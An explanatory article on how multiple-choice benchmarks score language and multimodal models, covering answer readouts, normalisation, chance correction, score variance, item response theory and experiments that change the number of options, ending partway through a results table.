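# Multiple-choice tests as a measure of language and multimodal models: option count, question language and model size

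## Multiple-choice tests and how a model's answer is scored

In a multiple-choice test, a language model answers each question by picking from a short list of possible answers, one of which the test's makers have marked as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the marked answer. Much of what researchers report about language models comes from such tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. ARC has grade-school science questions, divided into an Easy and a Challenge set, and OpenBookQA combines elementary science facts with common sense.

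Multiple-choice tests seem easy to mark because nobody has to judge an essay, but the tester still has to decide how to determine which option a language model has chosen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the tester has to turn those probabilities, or the text the model writes with them, into a choice from the list. The method used can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models, so anyone judging how far to trust a gap between two scores has to start with that method.

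### One item, from question to mark

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about deserts. The question text, or stem, is "A desert environment is", and the options are (A) "dry and grass covered", (B) "lush and tropical", (C) "arid and parched", and (D) "dry, damp, and lush".

Option C is the key, meaning the option marked correct, and the other three options are distractors. The stem and options together form an item. The option count, K, includes the key, so K is 4 here. Blind guessing would get one in four such items right on average, which is called the chance level.

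The tester puts the item in a prompt with an instruction to choose an answer, and the model produces an output. A rule called the readout then turns the output into one of the four options. The item scores 1 if that option is the key and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average score over all n items in the test.

Suppose the prompt requires the exact form "Answer: [label]". In the illustration, the model then writes "Answer: D." Every readout and a human reader give D, which scores 0. Without that requirement, the model writes a few lines about low rainfall and ends by saying that the most probable answer may be C. A human reader and a second language model used to find the answer in the text both record C, which scores 1. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters gives A, which scores 0. A search for stock phrases such as "the correct answer is C" finds nothing, because "may be C"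 is not on its list, and this also scores 0.

### Three readouts

The readout that needs the least computation compares the probabilities of the option labels. The prompt lists the options with their letters and ends in "Answer:". In one pass, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the tester takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the answer, without having the model write anything. A model tuned for conversation may put most of its probability on an opening such as "Sure", which leaves little for the labels being compared. Even when a model would open with a letter, that letter can differ from the one this readout selects. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one option's label exists as two tokens, with and without a leading space, each with a probability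 of 0.25. Their sum beats a rival label at 0.40, but a model that writes its most likely token would write the rival.

Another readout compares the probabilities of the option texts. In its usual form, the cloze format, the prompt contains only the stem. The tester appends each option in turn and measures how probable the model finds those words as a continuation. For an option *a* with tokens a₁ to aₘ after a context *x*, the log-likelihood is

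ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

No term can be above zero, so every extra token tends to pull the sum down and short options have an advantage that has nothing to do with their sense. Testers correct for this by normalising. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes division by the number of tokens or bytes; many testers divide by the number of characters. A different correction subtracts log P(a), the log-probability of the option without the question, so that a phrase gets no credit for being common. Its name is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. Some invented figures for two of the desert options show what is at stake:

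| Option | ℓ(a) | Characters | ℓ(a) per character | log P(a) without the stem | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. dry and grass covered | −9.0 | 21 | −0.43 | −13.0 | 4.0 |
| C. arid and parched | −8.0 | 16 | −0.50 | −14.0 | 6.0 |

The same model's answer is C under the raw sum or PMI, but A under length normalisation. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, addresses this by specifying which normalisation to use for each dataset. For example, it uses none where the only answers are "yes" and "no".

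*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a further difficulty with option texts. Different strings can express the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", and they share a finite amount of probability. A model that would naturally call a desert "hot and dry" has less probability left for "arid and parched". Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI to correct for this and found consistent gains on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. But Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that normalisation did not improve accuracy for some models and sometimes reduced it.

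The remaining readout lets the model write and then extracts a choice from the text. Of the three readouts, only this one suits a model that reasons at length before answering. The simpler extraction tool is a regular expression, a pattern of characters such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. The alternative is an extractor, a second language model that reads the output and reports the choice. Current pipelines often combine the two. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) runs five patterns and then an extractor, and keeps the extractor's result if there is one. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instructs its extractor not to solve the question itself and allows it to return "no answer" or "multiple answers".

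How the prompt presents the options and how the answer is scored are separate choices, though people often treat them as one. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options with labels and the model answers with a label. But a tester can show the same labelled list and score the full option texts instead, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) does in one of its conditions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) also test a hybrid that lists the options without labels and scores their texts.

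All of this also applies to multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. The input contains the image along with the stem, and the tester can still read label probabilities, as the system in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does. The image adds another source of error, since a model may know the fact but misread the image, or get the answer from the words without using the image.

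*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared label probabilities with written answers on MMLU for six models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the two readouts differed on 51.4% of items, and accuracy was 34.9% by label probability and 41.0% by written answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on 9.0% of items, but the accuracies were 65.9% and 66.3%. Two readouts can give nearly the same accuracy while differing on which items the model got right, because the differences cancel out in the total.

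### Where the letter format came from

Until about 2022, nearly everyone tested large language models in the cloze format. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models like the original GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, and their free text was often impossible to interpret as an answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) argued for having models answer with letters instead, because cloze scores mix up a text's likelihood as an answer with its likelihood as English. A line from *Macbeth*, for example, loses probability because its English is unusual, even when it is the right answer. The cloze format also prevents the model from comparing the options, makes the result depend on the normalisation, and requires K passes through the model for an item with K options (2K with PMI), whereas letters require one.

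To answer with a letter, however, a model must link each letter to the option beside it, a skill that Robinson and colleagues called multiple choice symbol binding. When they showed GPT-3 an item with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, it gave the highest probability to A. It did the same when they put French beans first and pizza last. To measure the skill, they presented 100 OpenBookQA items with the options in all 24 possible orders and recorded, for each item, the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequently chosen option. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option is labelled A in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex, a GPT-3 model further trained on program code, and the largest InstructGPT model, further trained to follow instructions, scored far higher.

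The accuracies followed the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with its best cloze normalisation and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% and 83.0%. Across 20 datasets, with solved examples in the prompt, Codex scored an average of 9.7 percentage points higher with letters than with cloze. This comparison favoured cloze, because it used the cloze normalisation that scored highest on each dataset. Cloze scored higher than letters on four datasets, three of which tend to have very short answers. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the options, cloze accuracy fell by 12.4% on average and letter accuracy by 1.3%, which supports their claim that cloze scores depend on how the text looks.

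These models are out of date, but the switch they encouraged makes it misleading to compare old scores with newer ones. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, reran several models on ARC Challenge both ways and compared the results with their developers' published scores. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35.5 points. The published figures match a test of each option in isolation for the older model and a test with all options in view for the newer one. When Borchmann tested both models the same way, Llama 2 scored 57.4% and Llama 3 scored 64.2% with options in isolation, and they scored 79.6% and 91.3% with all options in view. The real gap was therefore about 7 or 12 points, depending on the format. The format behind each published score is inferred from the matching numbers, because developers seldom state their set-up, but the differences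 between formats are large enough to make the inference convincing.

Part of the explanation is that some questions can't be answered without seeing the options. For example, whether "puppy" is the right answer to a question about which animal has the greatest mass depends on whether the other options are lizards or elephants. Borchmann, who used GPT-4o to classify the questions, estimates that 31% of ARC Challenge items are of this kind. The cloze format is still used despite this, and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both formats as common. Which format suits a model depends largely on the model's size.

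### What extraction does to a score

Once models write their answers out, the weak point moves to the extraction. Molfese and colleagues ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU with 5,700 items. They used four kinds of prompt, and four annotators read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux outputs to establish what the model had actually answered. The average accuracies on MMLU-Redux, in per cent, were:

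| Prompt | Patterns (18 regular expressions) | Label probabilities | Extractor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand on form | 57.8 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 57.6 | not applicable | 60.3 |
| Fixed form, "Answer: [label]" | 57.7 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| Five solved examples | 60.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

The readouts hardly differ when the model answers in a fixed form, but with free text they differ enough to change the conclusion. With patterns, reasoning first shows no gain over the fixed form (57.6 against 57.7), whereas the extractor shows a gain of 2.3 points. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned outputs. They also agreed less with the annotators when the model reasoned first. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 100 is perfect, was 97.9 with the fixed form and 84.3 with reasoning.

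Averages over eight models do not show the most serious effect of the scoring method, which is that it can reverse the ranking of two models. On OpenBookQA, when the prompt did not require a particular answer format, the patterns scored Llama-3.1-8B at 81.4% and Qwen2.5-7B at 77.0%. On the same outputs, the extractor scored Llama at 81.4% and Qwen at 85.2%.

Extractors also make mistakes. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 outputs in which the reasoning supported one option but the last line named another, and the better of their two extractors flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. They also gave it text saying that one option was correct without identifying which. The extractor still returned an option on 58.9% of MMLU-Redux items, and 68.2% of those options were correct. It was answering the question itself, so its own knowledge can affect another model's score.

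They left out models above 8 billion parameters because of cost and guessed that larger ones would behave the same way. A bigger study, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), suggests that being larger does not protect a model from scoring errors. It scored 36 models of up to 70 billion parameters with patterns and compared the results with the verdicts of a large judge model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Pattern scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B's score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points and its ranking by nearly 18 places, but did not affect Gemma-3 27B. Only half a point of Qwen's loss came from answers the pattern could not find. The rest came from comparing the extracted text with the answer key. An exact comparison rejects "C. arid and parched" when the key is "C", and checking the rate of failed extractions would not reveal this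 error.

Not every benchmark is affected this much. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), better extraction of Korean answers barely changed the rankings by category. The paper counts a failed extraction as a wrong answer, on the grounds that following the required format is partly an ability in its own right. This is defensible, but the score then measures both answering correctly and following the format.

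### Why scores vary, and what they can miss

The readout is one of several things that can change a score while the question of interest stays the same:

- The items. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another n items of the same kind would give a somewhat different score.
- The order of the options, as with GPT-3 and the pizza.
- The format, which here includes the wording of the prompt, the readout and any normalisation. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two defensible set-ups and got rankings that were largely the reverse of each other. The set-ups differed in several respects at once, so no single choice explains the result.
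- Random decoding. A model that always writes its likeliest next token should produce the same text every time. If the tester has it draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, each run can end in a different answer.
- The training seed, meaning the random numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds will not score exactly alike. This matters most to someone who wants to compare recipes rather than two finished models.

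Reliability is how consistent a score stays when the tester repeats the measurement or changes something irrelevant. Validity is how well the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Either can fail without the other. For example, a test of ten excellent questions about deserts is valid but unreliable, because a model that could answer 70% of all such questions might easily get five right on one set of ten and nine on the next.

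Option D in the desert item illustrates the opposite failure. Nothing is both dry and damp, so a test taker can rule it out without knowing what a desert is. If all the distractors in a test of thousands of items were this easy to rule out, the test would return the same high score every time, in any order and any format, and would reveal very little about anyone's knowledge of deserts. Published benchmarks do contain such flaws. *BenchMarker* (2026) removed items with writing errors, including weak distractors, from 12 benchmarks, and the ranks of ten models shifted by up to two places, more than when items were removed at random. Checking only whether scores were steady would not have exposed the problem. Qian and colleagues, whose method selects set-ups by how steady and clear a signal they give, likewise warn that a set-up can do well on every such criterion while measuring something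 narrow.

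## How guessing and option count affect the error of a score

Lucky guesses raise a model's score by a predictable amount, which a tester can subtract. They also add noise that subtraction does not remove, because luck varies from one set of items to the next. The amount of noise depends on the number of options and on how much the model knows.

### The guessing model

Suppose a language model knows the answers to a share s of all the items its testers might have asked. It always gets those right, and on the rest it picks uniformly at random among the K options. Its expected accuracy is

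p = s + (1 − s)/K

A model that knows 60% of the answers should therefore score 80% with two options, 70% with four and 64% with ten. Solving for s turns an observed accuracy p̂ into an estimate of what the model knows:

ŝ = (p̂ − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This is chance-corrected accuracy, which averages 0 for blind guessing and equals 1 when every answer is right. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) uses it to compare tests with 4 and 100 options. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) also reports it, but warns that it is a reference transformation and not a validated estimate of knowledge. The warning is fair, because ŝ estimates s only if the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

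The same correction can be made item by item, by adding 1 point for a right answer and subtracting 1/(K − 1) for a wrong one, which is a third of a point with four options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how multimodal models understand the arts, scores its single-answer questions this way because their option counts differ. Correcting the total by the average chance level can give a different result. For example, a model might take a test in which half the items have two options and half have ten, and be able to answer 90% of the first half and 30% of the second without guessing, or 60% overall. If it guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is 66%. The item-by-item correction gives 60% on average, but correcting the total by the average chance level of 30% gives only 51%.

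The correction for guessing matters when option counts differ. If two models take the same test and every question has K options, the correction doesn't change which model scores higher or how strong the evidence for that is. With four options, for example, a gap of 3 points in accuracy becomes a gap of 4 points in ŝ, and the standard errors grow by the same factor.

### The noise that guessing adds

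If the n items are a random sample, each one scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the observed accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. The correction divides accuracy by (1 − 1/K), and so divides its variance by (1 − 1/K)². Substituting p = s(1 − 1/K) + 1/K and 1 − p = (1 − s)(1 − 1/K) gives

Var(ŝ) = [s(1 − s) + (1 − s)/(K − 1)] / n

The first term, s(1 − s), comes from the sampling of items and would remain even if the model never guessed. The second term is the noise from guessing. The model guesses on a share 1 − s of the items, and each guess has variance (1/K)(1 − 1/K), which the correction turns into 1/(K − 1).

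*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split for evaluations in general. Its "data variance" comes from the choice of questions, and its "prediction variance" from randomness in the answers to a given question. If a model guesses anew on each run, averaging over several runs reduces the error from guessing but not the error from the choice of questions. But a model that always outputs its most likely token makes the same guesses every time, so repeating the test does not average out the luck of whether those guesses match the key.

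For a test of 1,000 items, the formula gives these standard errors for ŝ, in percentage points:

| Share known (s) | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 10 | No guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Adding options reduces the variance most for weak models, because they guess most often. At s = 0.1, going from four options to ten roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of items would. At s = 0.9, it cuts the variance by about a fifth.

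The standard error of the raw accuracy can move the other way. For the model that knows 60%, it rises from 1.3 points with two options to 1.4 with four and 1.5 with ten, because accuracy falls towards 50%, where a proportion varies most. But the standard error of the estimate of s falls from 2.5 points with two options to 1.7 with ten, because a 10-point difference in knowledge changes accuracy by only 5 points with two options and by 9 with ten. A benchmark with slightly wider error bars on its raw scores may therefore be better for telling models apart.

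### When a model does not guess blindly

All of this assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any option on an item it does not know. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, give strong evidence against this. They recorded the label probabilities of 189 language models on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability using only the items it got wrong and the distractor it preferred on each. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the one based on all the data. If wrong answers were uniform guesses, the choice of distractor would carry no information about ability.

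The formulas above still hold in this case if 1/K is replaced by c, the average chance that a model gets an item right when it does not know the answer. The effective option count is then 1/c, the number of equally tempting options that would give the same chance. In the desert item, ruling out the self-contradictory option D leaves an effective count of three.

Correcting a score for guessing by the printed number of options overestimates what a model knows if the model can rule out some of the wrong options. Suppose two models can each rule out one of the three distractors on every item they do not know. The first knows 60% of the answers, so its expected accuracy is 73.3%, and the usual correction for four options gives 64.4%. The second knows 10%, so its expected accuracy is 40%, and the correction gives 20%, double the true share. Adding items does not reduce this error, which also narrows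 the apparent gap between the models from 50 points to 44.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models benefit from elimination by pooling options. It took five four-option questions about one passage from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and asked the model to match each question to its answer in a single list of all 20 options. A model that recognises the right answers should lose no accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested, fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, whereas Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Blind guessing explains only part of Qwen's drop. Under the guessing model, its 70.4% implies s = 0.61 and a pooled accuracy of about 62.5%, so it lost roughly 16 more points when options written for neighbouring questions were added.

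The longer list of options did not cause the lower scores. When Eltahir and colleagues kept 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to questions from other groups, every text model scored at least as high as on the original items, which had four well-chosen options.

Partial knowledge makes even the meaning of s uncertain. A model that can narrow every four-option item down to two options, and then guesses, scores 50% on average. The correction puts the share of answers it knows at a third, although it actually has partial knowledge of every item and full knowledge of none. Whether its score would fall with ten options depends on whether it could also rule out the six new distractors, which the model of guessing does not cover.

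The effective count can also be higher than the printed one. If a model picks the same kind of tempting distractor on half of the four-option items it can't solve and guesses at random on the other half, c is 1/8 and the effective count is eight. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose a way to distinguish such shared errors from guessing among students. They calculate the entropy of the wrong answers, which is highest when students spread their errors evenly over the distractors and lowest when they all pick the same one. On a standard mechanics test, most wrong answers to the lowest-entropy items matched misconceptions that researchers had already documented through interviews. A low score on such an item therefore reflects a shared error rather than bad luck in guessing.

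Preferences for certain labels affect the average score less. If a model answers A whenever it is unsure, and the keys are spread evenly over the positions, it still gets 1/K of those items right. Bayram's test of 12,000 ten-option questions has between 1,131 and 1,273 keys in each position, so always choosing the same letter would score at most 10.6%. Yet a Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters was right on 56.1% of the items when the key was in one position and on 17.4% when it was in another, a difference that can't be seen in its overall accuracy of 34.8%. Each position had different questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

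The guessing model also assumes that the tested model always scores on what it knows. Ambiguous keys break this assumption, because if two options are defensible and the key accepts only one, a model that understands the question may still lose the point. Adding options makes this more likely, especially when a question asks which option does not belong to a category, because almost any unrelated option will be a correct answer. Bayram expanded Turkish questions from five options to ten by taking options from other questions. One reviewer marked 47 of 200 sampled items as having several acceptable answers, and another marked 31 and left 25 unresolved. The two sets of judgments were not independent, so they are only a rough guide to how common the problem is.

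Failures of these kinds can affect accuracy more than guessing does. Bayram calculated that increasing the number of options from five to ten would lower GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 0.8 points through its effect on blind guessing, but observed a drop of 10.6 points. Lee and Son found that chance-corrected accuracy, which should stay constant under the guessing model, fell for all five of their models when the number of options rose from 4 to 100.

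### The three-parameter item response model

Designers of human exams have long used a more flexible version of the guessing model. It belongs to item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of items together. In the three-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a test taker answers correctly when the item is "much too difficult" for them, in the words of *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025).

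If L stands for the fraction 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), the formula becomes P = L + (1 − L)c. This is the guessing model again, with L as the probability of knowing the item. The average of L over all items corresponds to s, and each item has its own effective option count, 1/c. When ability θ equals difficulty b, L is one half, so the chance of a right answer on a four-option item with c = 0.25 is 62.5%.

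Researchers can fix c or estimate it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it to 1/K, which assumes blind guessing. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated it for each item from the answers of more than 3,000 models. They describe it more cautiously, as the chance that weaker models answer correctly "for unintended reasons". One of their five benchmarks, GSM8K, has numerical answers and no options, so c cannot reflect the number of options there.

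The parameter c is hard to estimate because an item's floor is visible only in the answers of models far too weak for it, and there may be few of those. Li and colleagues had to drop the weakest models because their answers made the estimates unstable. Fei and colleagues call guessing parameters "usually poorly identified", meaning that quite different values fit the data about equally well, and Diener and colleagues cite earlier work that found them biased and unstable.

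In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), adding the guessing parameter c changed the fit very little. On the English business questions of MMLU, the average misfit per answer was 0.108 with difficulty alone, 0.066 with discrimination added and 0.062 with c added as well. On the English humanities questions, adding c made the fit slightly worse. Adding c made about as little difference on MGSM, whose mathematics problems have no options to guess from. Models may still be guessing on MMLU, because a curve without a floor can match one with a floor over the range of abilities tested. But an estimate of c from such a fit is weak evidence of how many options an item effectively has.

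### What exams for people show

Research on human exams has mostly found that any reduction in noise from extra options improves the exam only slightly. Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles published over 80 years concluded that three options are best in most settings. *Distractor functioning in modified items* (2014) summarises its finding that, on average, going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on item difficulty, item discrimination or the reliability of scores. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's practical reason, which is that only three options are feasible in most cases because good distractors are hard to find.

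In *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*, Loudon and Macias-Muñoz (2018) ran a well-controlled test of the effect of option count with 662 students in a university physiology course. They wrote five-option questions and removed one or two distractors to make shorter versions. In each exam, a third of the students in each class saw a given question with three options, a third with four and a third with five. Over 138 questions, students answered 84% correctly with three options, 82% with four and 80% with five. These results closely fit the guessing model, which predicts 84%, 82% and 81% if students know 76% of the answers and guess the rest. One of two measures of discrimination improved slightly with five options, and the other did not change significantly.

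Loudon and Macias-Muñoz also found that accuracy rose more when they had happened to remove popular distractors, and hardly changed when they had removed unpopular ones. So the options were not equally tempting, and the good fit to three averages does not prove that the students guessed blindly.

Other student data are mixed on whether guessing explains why scores fall as options are added. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021) reports that accuracy fell from 90% with two options to 81% with eight. After correction for chance, those scores become 80% and 78%, and scores for the option counts in between range from 79% to 83%, so guessing accounts for most of the fall. But *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) found that psychology students did better with three options than with four even after correction. That result is less certain because the two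 groups took the course in different semesters.

The quality of the distractors seems to matter more than their number. *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Sunsundegui, Llorente-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared medical exam questions with two and three distractors and found no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination. All the distractors worked as intended in 38.8% of the questions with two, but in only 18% of those with three. An option that almost nobody picks barely raises the effective number of options.

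There is also a theoretical argument for three options, which Amos Tversky made in 1964. An exam with room for 120 options can hold 30 questions with four options or 40 with three. The four-option exam allows 4³⁰ patterns of answers, and the three-option exam allows 3⁴⁰, about ten times as many. As Loudon and Macias-Muñoz recount, Grier later objected that this accounts for the time spent reading options but not the time spent reading questions, so longer questions should have more options.

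The variance formula above leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the fixed cost of an item, such as reading its stem, equals the cost of h options, and the total budget is fixed. The variance of ŝ is then smallest at

K = 1 + √((1 + h)/s)

For a test taker who knows 60% of the answers, the best number of options per question (K) is about 2.3 if the stem takes no work, 3.9 if it takes as much work as four options, and 6.9 if it takes as much as twenty.

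Testing a language model takes compute, and how that compute divides between the question and its options depends on the readout. In the letter format, another option adds only a few words to the prompt, while a long passage or a page of written reasoning can make h large. This favours more options than a human exam would use. In the cloze format, the model has to process the stem again for every option, so h is close to zero, which again favours few options.

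Students and models also differ in their range of ability. For students who know 76% of the answers, the formula predicts that going from three options to five cuts the variance by only about 20%, which fits the small benefit found in exam studies. For a model that knows 10%, the same change cuts it by about 42%. Exams taken mainly by well-prepared students are therefore a poor guide to tests of weak models.

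The shortage of good distractors is a problem with the items and affects any test taker. Loudon and Macias-Muñoz cite an exception from medicine. Questions that described a patient's symptoms and listed 9 to 23 possible diagnoses worked better than versions with five, presumably because medicine supplies many plausible diagnoses. Most benchmark questions don't have that many plausible wrong answers. Fei and colleagues counted a distractor as informative if it was the single most likely answer at some level of ability. By this strict standard, many recent benchmarks average more than one informative distractor per item, although the items in their collection average nearly six options. Models may choose different distractors than students do, so benchmark makers have to use models' answers to check which distractors work.

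## Experiments that change the number of options

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected that MMLU's three distractors left models too many shortcuts, so their successor test, *MMLU-Pro*, raised the number of options from four to ten. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on its 12,032 questions than on MMLU. Scores also depended less on how the prompt was worded. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. The new test also separated strong models better, with GPT-4o leading GPT-4-Turbo by 8.9 points, compared with 2.2 on MMLU. These models are now obsolete, but the results still look like a good argument for ten options.

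The comparison by Wang and colleagues is a weak test of option count, because they changed the questions as well as the options. Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the fall in scores. Under the guessing model, GPT-4o's score should have fallen from 88.7% with four options to 86.4% with ten, but it fell to 72.6%. Llama-3-8B's should have fallen from 62.7% to 55.2%, but it fell to 35.4%.

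A larger part of the fall may come from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, 5,886 of 13,937 in total. If Llama-3-8B would have answered 90% of the removed questions correctly, its 62.7% on the whole test implies about 43% on the remaining questions, a fall of 20 points without any added options. Gemma-7B, which fell by 29 points, was one of the eight filtering models, so part of its fall follows from how the questions were chosen.

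Wang and colleagues then added questions from other sources, many of which require calculation. About 93% of the engineering questions come from a website of worked science problems, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores largely to these questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the two tests require different skills. MMLU-Pro's lower sensitivity to prompts is also hard to attribute to a single change. It may come from the extra distractors, or from questions on which a model works out an answer before it uses the options.

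Adding options to a test can introduce errors that reviewers then have to remove, as happened with MMLU-Pro. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new distractors, and a second model and human experts then checked them. The review found 2,266 supposed distractors that were correct answers. After the experts removed these, 83% of the questions still had ten options, and the average was 9.47.

### The same questions with five and ten options

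A better experiment keeps the questions and changes only the options. Bayram came close to this with the Turkish benchmark that adds five options from other questions to the original five. Of its 12,000 questions, 981 also appear in an older benchmark with their original options, and GPT-6 Astra answered both versions:

| | Right with ten options | Wrong with ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with five options | 804 | 115 |
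| Wrong with five options | 11 | 51 |

Accuracy fell by 10.6 points, from 93.7% to 83.1%. The 95% interval for the fall is 8.5 to 12.7 points, so random sampling of questions can't explain it.

The loss of lucky guesses cannot explain the drop either, since it accounts for only 0.8 of those points. The corrected score with five options is ŝ = (0.937 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.921, and blind guesses on the remaining 7.9% of questions would give an accuracy of 92.9% with ten options. That is a loss of about 8 questions, whereas Astra's net loss was 104. Even with so many options that no guess ever succeeded, accuracy would fall only to 92.1%.

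Astra answered 115 questions correctly with five options but not with the larger set. When options were added, it chose a borrowed option on 102 of these questions, chose an original distractor on 11, and gave no valid answer on two. Bayram also shuffled and relabelled the options, which changed the relative order of the original five on 973 of the 981 questions. If shuffling alone had done much harm, Astra should have chosen original distractors more often. The 13 losses that did not involve a borrowed option were nearly offset by 11 questions that Astra got right only with the larger set. This suggests that the added options caused most of the losses, but does not establish it, because the shuffle could also have made Astra more likely to choose some borrowed options.

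The selection method helps explain why the borrowed options were so attractive. Bayram's program collected candidates from up to 60 other questions in the same subject section, and a language model had to choose five, even when all were poor. Bayram told the model to avoid adding a second right answer, but the model couldn't reject a question altogether.

Negative questions show how this goes wrong. Take "Which of these is not a desert?", with the options Sahara, Gobi, Atacama, Kalahari and Danube. The correct answer is Danube, but if the five extra options come from a question about mountains, they are all correct too. Bayram used a list of Turkish negative words and endings to flag negative questions. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points, from 88.4% to 64.0%, on the 250 flagged questions among the 981, and by 5.9 points on the other 731. Bayram chose this split after looking at the responses, which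 would normally be a reason for caution, but the difference is large and has an obvious mechanism. Negation itself was not the obstacle, since Astra scored only 1.2 points lower on flagged questions than on the rest across the whole older benchmark, where every question has its original five options.

The audit of 200 questions supports this explanation but does not settle how much it accounts for. About half of the audited questions were negative, compared with a quarter of the benchmark. After weighting to correct for this, one reviewer judged both the key and a borrowed option defensible on 15.6% of questions, and the other did so on 6.3%. At those rates, a model that picked evenly between two right answers would lose about 3 to 8 points. This estimate is crude, because neither reviewer was a subject expert and the audited questions were sampled from the benchmark rather than from the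 981, but it is still several times the effect of guessing. A model that recognises two right answers must still choose one, and *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* suggests that models may often regard several options as correct.

The fall on questions without a negative word was 5.9 points, of which guessing explains about 0.6. Some of these questions probably also have a second right answer. On others, the borrowed options may have worked as distractors and exposed a model that could recognise the key among five options without being sure of it. Bayram's data come from a single model and can't separate these two explanations.

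### From 4 to 100 options

Lee and Son reduced the problem of ambiguous keys by choosing a task in which software can check the distractors. Each item asks for the one Korean sentence in a list that contains a spelling or spacing error. They kept a sentence as a distractor only if three spell checkers accepted it, and kept an error only if all three flagged it. They placed each of 30 faulty sentences among 3, 9, 19, 49 or 99 correct ones. They ran 1,000 trials for each faulty sentence and option count, with new distractors and a newly shuffled list each time. The distractors were short, simple sentences in the easy condition and sentences of any difficulty in the full condition.

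The table gives chance-corrected accuracy in per cent. The last three models come from the Korean companies SK Telecom, Naver and LG.

| Model | Easy, K = 4 | Easy, K = 100 | Full, K = 4 | Full, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 71.4 |
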